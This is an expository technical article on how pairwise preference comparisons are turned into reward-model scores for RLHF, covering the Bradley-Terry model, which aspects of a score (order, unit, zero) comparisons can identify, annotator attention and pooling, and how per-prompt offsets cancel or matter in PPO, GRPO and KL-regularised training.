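# Absolute scores from pairwise preference models and the choice of reference anchor

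## How pairwise choices become a reward

A preference model predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a judge will prefer. Developers of language models fit preference models to large records of such choices, made by people or by other language models, and then use the models in reinforcement learning. The language model being trained writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The records contain only comparisons between two responses, but the training procedure needs a score for each individual response. What, then, does a score of 2.7 mean?

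An absolute score from a pairwise preference model means something, though less than a mark out of ten would. We can find out what it means by following the steps that turn pairwise choices into a reward.

### Why developers collect comparisons

Having judges score each response directly would avoid the difficulty, but they usually aren't asked to because they do it badly. In an early essay, Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Paul Christiano imagined himself as the rater and found that his feeling about an action depended on what the system was capable of and what else it might have done. He had no settled sense of how good the action was in isolation. In his view, spreading scores carefully over a scale does not solve the problem, because two requirements conflict: the scores must register small differences in quality, so that the system has an incentive to make small improvements,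 and they must stay consistent from one judgement to the next.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer, and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it. The team found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

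The habit carried over to language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any individual ratings as metadata. In many labelling interfaces, labellers also record how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers mostly discard the strength and keep the direction. Meta used the strength to train the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

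Language models now do much of the judging, which makes it easier to test whether comparing is more reliable than scoring. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two judge models assess six candidate responses to each of 300 situations. The judges' ratings of each candidate relative to the others correlated at 0.71 when they compared candidates directly and at 0.36 when they scored them separately. The study estimates that reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven judge calls per candidate with separate scoring and 1.6 with comparison. The advantage was smaller when measured against the majority of human rankings, where comparison had an accuracy of 0.73 and separate scoring 0.63 to 0.69. For general quality, separate scores were already fairly reliable.

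*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows one reason for the gap in a preregistered test of two judge models of different strength on descriptions from a simulated landing task. Both judges compared descriptions more accurately than they scored them. The stronger judge ranked better than the weaker one but scored worse, because its scores clustered at the ends of the scale, with 274 descriptions receiving 0 and 731 receiving 9. As a result, half of the pairs derived from these scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when the same judge ranked.

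*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparing two responses side by side amplifies small and often unimportant differences, such as tone, and makes judges more prone to favour the longer response or the one in a particular position on the page. The argument for comparisons is therefore about their reliability, and it is stronger for some criteria than for others. None of this literature shows that absolute quality does not exist or that judges have no sense of it. Developers collect comparisons because they are the better data available, even though they leave some information out.

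### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning wins and losses into scores is an old problem. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced the standard solution in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Statisticians have since applied it to sport, psychological measurement and voting. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

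$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{with} \quad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, converts the probability back into the difference. Elo ratings in chess use a similar curve to predict how often one player beats another from the gap in their ratings.

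Suppose three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, have scores 0, 1 and 3. B scores 1 point higher than A, so it beats A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Likewise, C beats B with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and A with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the sigmoid formula. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks higher. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, the share of annotators who pick B over A is exactly $\sigma(r_B - r_A)$. Under these assumptions, the chance comes from which annotator is drawn, and the 0.73 means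 that about 73 out of a hundred annotators drawn at random choose B. Replacing the logistic distribution with the normal gives a different and equally respectable model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

The formula only approximates how real people judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they keep making mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The plain formula instead lets the error rate shrink towards zero as the gap between scores grows. Under Christiano and colleagues' assumption, C would beat A 91% of the time instead of 95%, and no response could be expected to win more than 95% of the time, however large its lead.

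### The training loss

Each team in a sports league plays many matches, so a statistician can estimate a separate score for each one. The same holds when people rank chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But in a typical dataset of responses, each response is compared only once, with one other response. $N$ responses therefore come with only $N/2$ comparisons, and a new response has none. These are too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so developers instead train a network to compute the score from the text, so that what it learns from one pair applies to similar pairs.

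The usual network is a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number $r_\theta(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

averaged over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

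*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences", and the description is exact. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a number through the sigmoid. Here the outcome is whether the first response won, and the number is the first response's score minus the second's.

In the running example, suppose the network currently scores A at 0 and B at 1, so it predicts B with probability 0.73. A label for B gives a loss of $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and a label for A gives a loss of $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Each label for B widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, the probability the model gave to A, and each label for A narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. If judges choose B in 73% of cases, these gradients cancel on average and the gap stays at 1. If they choose B more often, the gap grows until the predicted probability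 matches the observed frequency. The calculation uses only the difference between the two scores.

### Reward models and pairwise judges

A network of this kind is a reward model. It scores one response at a time and predicts a choice by subtracting one score from another. A second kind of preference model, the pairwise judge, must take both responses as input together. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a pointwise model maps a prompt and a response to a number, $R(p, \tau) = r$, while a pairwise model maps a prompt and two responses to the preferred one, $R(p, \tau_1, \tau_2) = \tau^*$.

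The most common pairwise judge today is a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert reproduces an influential template, which contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to disregard the answers' order and length, explain briefly, and then give a verdict of A, B or tie. Such a judge can compare the answers directly, for example by checking which is right when they give different dates. Judging many responses this way takes more computation than using a reward model, which needs only eight readings for eight responses, because those responses form 28 pairs.

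Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a pairwise judge can only compare two responses. To score response C, someone must choose an anchor to compare it with, and the score is C's result against that anchor. A reward model outputs a number for a single response, but it is trained on the same sort of comparisons, and its loss depends only on the difference between the numbers it gives two responses. Having a single number for each response makes a reward model convenient to use, but the number is easy to misread as a measurement of quality.

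### From score to policy

In reinforcement learning the model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, and it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training begins from a base policy $\pi_0$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

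The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over the new policy's responses, so it grows as the policy favours responses that the base policy rarely gave. The constant $\beta$ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of divergence. With $\beta = 1$, a response that has become twenty times as likely as under the base policy receives a penalty of $\ln 20$, about 3.0, which is as much as C's whole lead over A.

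Zhao gives two reasons for using the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted, where the model's scores are most trustworthy, and it limits the size of the policy's moves. Without the penalty, optimisation can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The penalty is less widely used than it was, and Lambert notes that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

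Listing every possible response to compute the best policy is infeasible, so training uses responses sampled from the policy. The algorithm makes each sampled response more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much its reward exceeds the expected reward. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict at each token the remaining reward after the KL penalty. PPO subtracts this prediction from the reward as a baseline. It also clips its updates, so that moving a token's probability past a set limit does not improve the objective any further.

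Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of A, B and C, the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 1.25, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34. B's reward is below the group's mean, so GRPO would make B less likely even though most judges prefer it to A.

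Both algorithms start from the raw score, and the raw score is where the comparisons run out. Christiano and colleagues already noticed this in 2017, and shifted their rewards to a mean of zero before training because the position of the rewards was "underdetermined" by the learning problem. The three responses make the point in a few lines. Add 100 to every score, so that A has 100, B has 101 and C has 103:

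| Pair | Gap with scores 0, 1, 3 | Gap with scores 100, 101, 103 | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 101 − 100 = 1 | 0.73 |
| C against B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 103 − 101 = 2 | 0.88 |
| C against A | 3 − 0 = 3 | 103 − 100 = 3 | 0.95 |

Every probability is the same, and so is the training loss on any set of recorded choices among the three.

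## What comparisons determine and what they leave open

Adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as do many other changes, and economists classify utility scales by which such changes they allow. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a scale ordinal if any increasing transformation of it serves equally well, so that only the order of the options has meaning. A scale is cardinal if it can be changed only by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. They have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

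Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the probabilities of the observed choices determine it uniquely, given unlimited data and a correct model. For a reward model, we can ask whether the order of the scores, the differences between them, their unit and their zero are each identifiable.

### Order

Suppose every judge always picks C over B, B over A and C over A. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C fit these choices, but so do 0, 1 and 100, or −5, 2 and 2.01. Choices without noise determine only the order of the scores, and repeating the comparisons doesn't help because the answers never change. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Those two choices don't show which preference is stronger.

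Choices between gambles are an exception. Someone who maximises expected utility, and who prefers an even chance of $w$ or $z$ to an even chance of $y$ or $x$, must value $w$ above $x$ by more than $y$ above $z$. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and two collaborators tried to measure utility this way in the 1950s. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, the subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the experimenters switched to a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. The data were still inconclusive. Reward models train on choices between two texts, not between gambles, so this method can't be used for them.

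Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to be correct up to an increasing transformation, because picking the best of several responses depends only on their ranking. This holds for picking a response, but reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and stretching one part of the reward scale can change which policy has the higher average.

### Differences

Noisy choices carry more information. If B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 88% of the time, it is natural to conclude that C's lead over B is the larger of the two. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave conditions under which this inference is sound. In the restatement by Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, two conditions guarantee that there are scores $u$ with

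$$P(a \succ b) \ge P(c \succ d) \iff u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d).$$

The first is the quadruple condition: $a$ beats $b$ at least as often as $c$ beats $d$ if and only if $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $b$ beats $d$. Any scores of the required kind must satisfy it, since $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$ rearranges to $u(a) - u(c) \ge u(b) - u(d)$. The second condition, solvability, requires the set of options to be rich enough that if $a$ beats $b$ with probability above some value $\pi$ and beats $c$ with probability below it, $a$ also beats some option with probability exactly $\pi$.

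Pairwise probabilities can determine scores even if we know only that the function linking score differences to probabilities is increasing. Suppose A scores 0, C scores 1, and a response M beats A exactly as often as it loses to C. Equal probabilities mean equal differences, so M must score one half. Another response halfway between A and M must score one quarter, and so on. If the set of responses is rich enough, repeated halving fixes every score once we have chosen two of them, so the comparisons leave open only a shift and a change of scale.

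With few options, the comparisons don't fully determine the spacing between scores. Our three responses could score 0, 1 and 5 instead of 0, 1 and 3 if the link function gives 0.73 at a difference of 1, 0.88 at 4 and 0.95 at 5, as many increasing functions do. Written responses can't satisfy solvability exactly, because there are only countably many texts and uncountably many probabilities, but a close approximation to each midpoint would be enough. The theorem also requires exact probabilities for every pair, which is harder to meet because a typical preference dataset has one label for each pair it covers and none for the rest.

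The quadruple condition can also fail when the options have a clear order. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs choice probabilities in which a better option is always more likely to be chosen over any given alternative. Among four of his options, ranked from best to worst, the first beats the second 56% of the time, and the third beats the fourth equally often. If these probabilities depended only on score differences, the first would beat the third as often as the second beats the fourth. But the first beats the third 75% of the time and the second beats the fourth 83% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce these probabilities through differences alone.

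*Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. It rejected the hypothesis that people choose an option more reliably the more strongly they prefer it, but the choices fit a looser model in which probabilities depend on the two utilities in some other way. Gambles are very different from chatbot responses, but the result is a reason to treat the difference rule as an assumption that might be false.

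Even if the rule holds, the differences between scores depend on how the model is written. In an older form of the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive strength $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$ and beats another with probability $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Our scores of 0, 1 and 3 become strengths of 1, 2.7 and 20.1, with identical predictions. C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A on the first scale, but about ten times as large on the second. Baccelli and Mongin call such a scale relatively cardinal, meaning that it is cardinal once we agree on a format for the representation. Choice frequencies give no reason to prefer one format as the measure of quality. A response with a single typo might lose to its corrected version 99% of the time, although hardly anyone cares much about the typo.

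### The unit

The Bradley-Terry model goes further than Debreu's conditions because it specifies the link function completely. If B beats A with probability 0.73, the difference between their scores must be $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. The unit therefore comes from the assumption about noise. Sun and colleagues write the general case as $\sigma\big((r_i - r_j)/b\big)$, where $b$ measures the spread of the noise, and note that the scores can absorb $b$. A reward model fitted with $b = 1$ thus estimates the true difference divided by the judges' actual $b$. If hurried judges are twice as noisy as careful ones, B beats A only 62% of the time with the same two responses, and the fitted difference drops from 1 to 0.5.

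Changing the shape of the noise changes the relative sizes of the gaps too. The table converts the same two frequencies into gaps under three assumptions. The last, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, allows for 10% random answers.

| Assumed noise | B's lead over A (B wins 73.1%) | C's lead over B (C wins 88.1%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
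| Normal with standard deviation 1 (Thurstone) | 0.62 | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| Logistic, with 10% of answers random | 1.13 | 2.49 | 2.19 |

Comparing A and C directly could in principle show which row is right. Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A 95.3% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 96.4%, but telling these apart would take more than a thousand judgements of that pair.

A similar ambiguity arises in personalisation. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer from a user's choices how much weight the user gives each of several qualities. Their model divides the weighted score by a temperature, which controls how sharply the user responds to differences. Doubling both the weights and the temperature therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

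Since the unit rests on fixed noise, a model that learns the noise loses the unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that output two numbers per response, a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so as to represent disagreement among judges. The predicted probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

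where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their Proposition 1 states that two changes leave this probability as it was: adding a constant to all the means, and multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict that the second response wins 76% of the time. So do means of 0 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. A large learned variance may therefore reflect real disagreement or just a large unit.

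The proposition uses one multiplier for the whole dataset. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own multiplier, because the multiplier still cancels from the fraction. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 4 on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges disagree more about the second. Fang and colleagues determine both the unit and the zero of the scale by adding labels that record whether a response passes each of two quality thresholds.

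### The zero

For the zero the Bradley-Terry model offers no help. Let $r(x, y)$ be any reward model, let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

The two models give every choice the same probability, so they have the same loss on every possible dataset of comparisons within prompts. The converse holds as well. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probabilities for all pairs of responses to $x$. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so their differences must match. Fix one response $y_0$ and rearrange:

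$$r'(x, y) - r(x, y) = r'(x, y_0) - r(x, y_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $y$, so the two models' scores differ by a constant for each prompt. This constant, the offset, is the only thing left undetermined once the probabilities and the link function are known.

If responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can have a different offset. Suppose three answers to a tax question have scores of 0, 1 and 3, and three poems about autumn have the same scores. Adding 50 to each poem's score puts the worst poem far above the best tax answer without changing the training loss. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural reward model converges to the true reward "up to an additive constant". Their bound applies to the difference in reward between two compared responses, so if no comparison crosses prompts, the constant can differ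 for each prompt.

A trained network still outputs a definite number for each response, so its scores include some offset. Part of this offset is left over from initialisation. Many networks add a bias term to the final score. The bias cancels from every difference, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value unless training also shrinks weights towards zero. The same is true of any part of the final layer that responds only to the prompt. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that, in a linear model, comparisons supply no direct information about directions outside the span of the differences between the compared items.

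The rest of the offset is a side effect of sharing parameters across prompts. A network might learn from thousands of prompts that a worked example makes a response better, and add a point whenever it detects one. If every response to a prompt contains a worked example, all their scores rise by a point. The training data indirectly influenced that offset, but no comparison between responses to that prompt could confirm or correct it. Two networks trained from different starting weights can predict the same choice in every comparison but have different offsets on every prompt.

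### Gaps in the comparisons and undefeated responses

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known for every pair within a prompt, but real datasets cover only some pairs. We can represent the data as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that judges have compared. If a chain of lines joins two responses, we can find the difference between their scores by adding up the differences along the chain. Otherwise, the comparisons don't determine the difference. The survey by Fang and colleagues therefore makes a connected graph a condition of identifiability. If the graph is connected, fixing one number, such as the sum of the scores, determines every score. Each separate piece of a disconnected graph has its own offset.

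If responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, the comparison graph has at least one separate component per prompt. If each response also appears in only one comparison, every component is a single pair. For example, when four responses to a prompt are compared as A with B and C with D, the comparisons don't determine where A stands relative to C. A reward model still scores both, based on what it learned from other pairs.

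Connection alone does not keep the scores finite. Suppose C has met B ten times and won every time. If C's score is 3 above B's, the probability of this record is $\sigma(3)^{10} = 0.62$. With a gap of 5 it is 0.94, and with a gap of 10 it is above 0.999. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite estimate. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that gives the exact condition. Estimates are finite and unique, apart from the usual shift, exactly when every split of the items into two groups leaves some item in each group that has beaten an item in the other.

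A dataset with only one comparison per response fails this test for every pair, since every winner is undefeated. Fitting a separate score to each response would make the gap in every pair infinite. In practice the gaps stay finite because the network fits many pairs with the same weights, because training stops early, or because developers penalise large scores. A penalty, or a prior distribution over the scores, guarantees a finite answer, but it also partly determines the size of the largest gaps.

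Even when large gaps are finite, they are sensitive to small changes in the win probability. Raising the probability from 0.495 to 0.505 increases the log-odds by 0.04, while raising it from 0.985 to 0.995 increases them by 1.11. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should pair responses of similar quality.

### Attention and defaults

All this takes the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. A judge who skims breaks it in a way that choices alone may not expose. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the log-odds of a choice with

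$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the judge would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty) measures how much of that difference the judge notices. The default $\eta$ covers habits such as choosing the first response or the more confident one. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary from pair to pair. An even split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that is hard to spot.

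In the running example, B beats A with log-odds of 1. A gap of 1 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) produces this result, as does a gap of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$. A gap of −5 with full attention and a default of 6 also produces it, even though A is then much better than B. Xing's Proposition 3 extends this to any number of pairs. For any choice of rewards and attention levels, the model fits perfectly if each default is set to the part of the log-odds they fail to explain. If defaults are forbidden, the rewards must agree in direction with the majority on each pair, but attention can still stretch or shrink every gap, so the comparisons determine only an order.

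The harm from judges' inattention depends on how their attention varies across comparisons and what they default to. If attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, only the reward's unit changes. If the default acts as a bonus for each response, such as one for being concise, a Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly but its scores include the bonus, so a good fit is not evidence that judges attended to the right thing.

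Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Xing considers three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose judges prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time, because Z's faults are obvious next to Y and hard to see next to X. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and on a single scale X's lead over Z would have to be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, not 0.4. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks Y first, with scores of 1.11 for Y, 0.98 for X and 0 for Z.

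This kind of distortion is detectable because the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons no longer sum to zero, as a single scale requires. Xing tested for it in 15,001 human votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no scale can represent was 4.2% of the total, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). The excess is small, though statistically significant when ties are excluded. It need not come from attention, since pooling votes across many prompts and people could also produce it.

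### People who differ in strength of preference

Pooling is a problem of its own. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 2 points and the other 40% prefer B by 10 points, and that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled probability that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.53.$$

If 60% of people prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 10, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices puts A ahead by 0.11. Yet the average utility difference is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.8$, so people are much better off with B on average. The results differ because the sigmoid flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 5 points already chooses it 99% of the time, so preferring it by 10 can hardly make them choose it more often. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.11 would produce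 the same pooled choices, so no method that uses only this pair's pooled win rate can tell the two populations apart.

More items help in theory. The survey by Fang and colleagues describes models that mix several groups, each with its own scores. Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that such mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable in general. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a mixture of two groups is identifiable for almost all parameter values if there are at least five items and judges have compared every pair. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, and each pair needs enough judgements to estimate its probability accurately. A dataset that compares each response only once doesn't have these repeated judgements. Recording who made each choice would help more directly, because we could then fit each person separately.

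Averaging utilities from separate fits requires a common unit across people, and choice frequencies do not supply one. We have been treating people who choose more consistently as people who care more, which may be wrong. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between pairs of tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The task had a right answer and did not involve anyone's values, yet the slope relating the size of the true difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. If judges of text vary as much in sharpness or effort, a person's large score gaps may reflect careful reading rather than stronger preferences.

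### Would more data or a larger model help?

More comparisons help with some of this by reducing the error in each estimated probability, connecting separate pieces of the graph, and giving undefeated responses a chance to lose. Each comparison helps less when attention is low. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better. For a 5% chance of error, the bound is about $3.24/(\beta\Delta)^2$ when $\beta\Delta$ is small. If $\beta\Delta$ is 0.1, the bound is about 324 labels, and cutting attention to a tenth multiplies it by a hundred.

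No number of comparisons within prompts can determine the offset $c(x)$, because, as we proved, $r$ and $r + c$ assign the same probability to every choice. For the same reason, comparisons cannot determine the shared scale of a learned mean and variance, or how log-odds divide into reward, attention and default. A larger network does not narrow the options, because it can represent more choices of $c(x)$.

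A large network that has learned what makes responses good across millions of prompts may well give a bad poem and a bad tax answer similar scores, even if it has never seen them compared. The proof doesn't rule this out. But accuracy on held-out comparisons within prompts can't show whether it has happened, because a network that shifted all its scores by a large, different amount for each prompt would do equally well on that test.

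Other kinds of data can provide information about how strong a preference is that more choices cannot. In the experiment with tilted bars, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Kaufmann and colleagues use such signals to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, for example by response time within each annotator's work, and train the reward model to reproduce the ranking. On synthetic data with simulated response times, their method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But the method learns about differences between scores, and an offset common to both scores cancels out no matter how well we measure the difference.

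Judges have to compare responses to different prompts to determine the offsets relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons and argue that they would improve the labels. Under their assumptions, two responses differ more in quality on average when their prompts differ, and larger differences are easier to judge correctly. They assume that a good poem and a good tax answer lie on one scale that annotators can perceive, which demands a lot of annotators. If this assumption holds, enough comparisons across prompts would reduce the thousands of free offsets to a single constant for the whole dataset.

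## When the missing zero matters in training

A reward model trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt has an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Developers have used such scores for years without much trouble because their training methods also compare responses only within a prompt, so the offset cancels. The offset matters when a step in the process treats the score as having a meaningful zero.

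### Why the offset usually cancels

The standard objective is expected reward minus the KL penalty. Adding $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ raises a policy's expected reward on that prompt by exactly $c(x)$, because its probabilities sum to 1. The penalty doesn't depend on the scores, so the objective rises by the same amount for every policy and the optimal policy doesn't change.

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, we can also write the best one down. Define

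$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for one prompt into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

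The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. An offset $c(x)$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes $\pi^*$ as a weighted geometric average of the base policy, with weight 1, and a distribution proportional to $e^r$, with weight $1/\beta$.

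Best-of-$n$ selection involves no training. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so the offset and unit of the scores have no effect.

Reinforcement learning algorithms can't compute $\pi^*$ directly. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward by averaging $r(x,y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$ over sampled responses. The offset adds $c(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)]$ to the expected value of this average, and that term equals $c(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$.

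Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy gradient unchanged only on average, and estimates from individual samples can vary widely. For example, suppose a policy picks A or B with equal probability and has one parameter, the log-odds of B. Sampling B gives a gradient estimate of half B's score, and sampling A gives minus half A's score. With scores of 0 for A and 1 for B, the estimates are 0 from A and 0.5 from B. With scores of 100 and 101, they are −50 and 50.5. Both pairs average 0.25, but the second requires far more samples to estimate that average accurately. Subtracting the policy's mean score first gives 0.25 from either sample, with either set of scores.

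The baseline in PPO and GRPO removes each prompt's offset from the rewards. PPO's value function has to learn the offset from experience, and its errors add noise until it does. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group of responses sampled for the same prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracting the group mean is equivalent to an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Only GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective.

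### The unit sets the strength of the penalty

The scores enter $\pi^*$ only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The table shows the best policy when the base policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

| Scores of A, B, C | $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
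| 100, 101, 103 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0, 2, 6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The last row shows what a reward model would learn from judges who are twice as noisy. The responses are the same, but the trained policy gives C 63% of the time instead of 84%. We can therefore infer little about the right $\beta$ for one reward model from a value that works well with another. If judges are noisier on some prompts than on others, a single $\beta$ also constrains the policy more on the noisier prompts.

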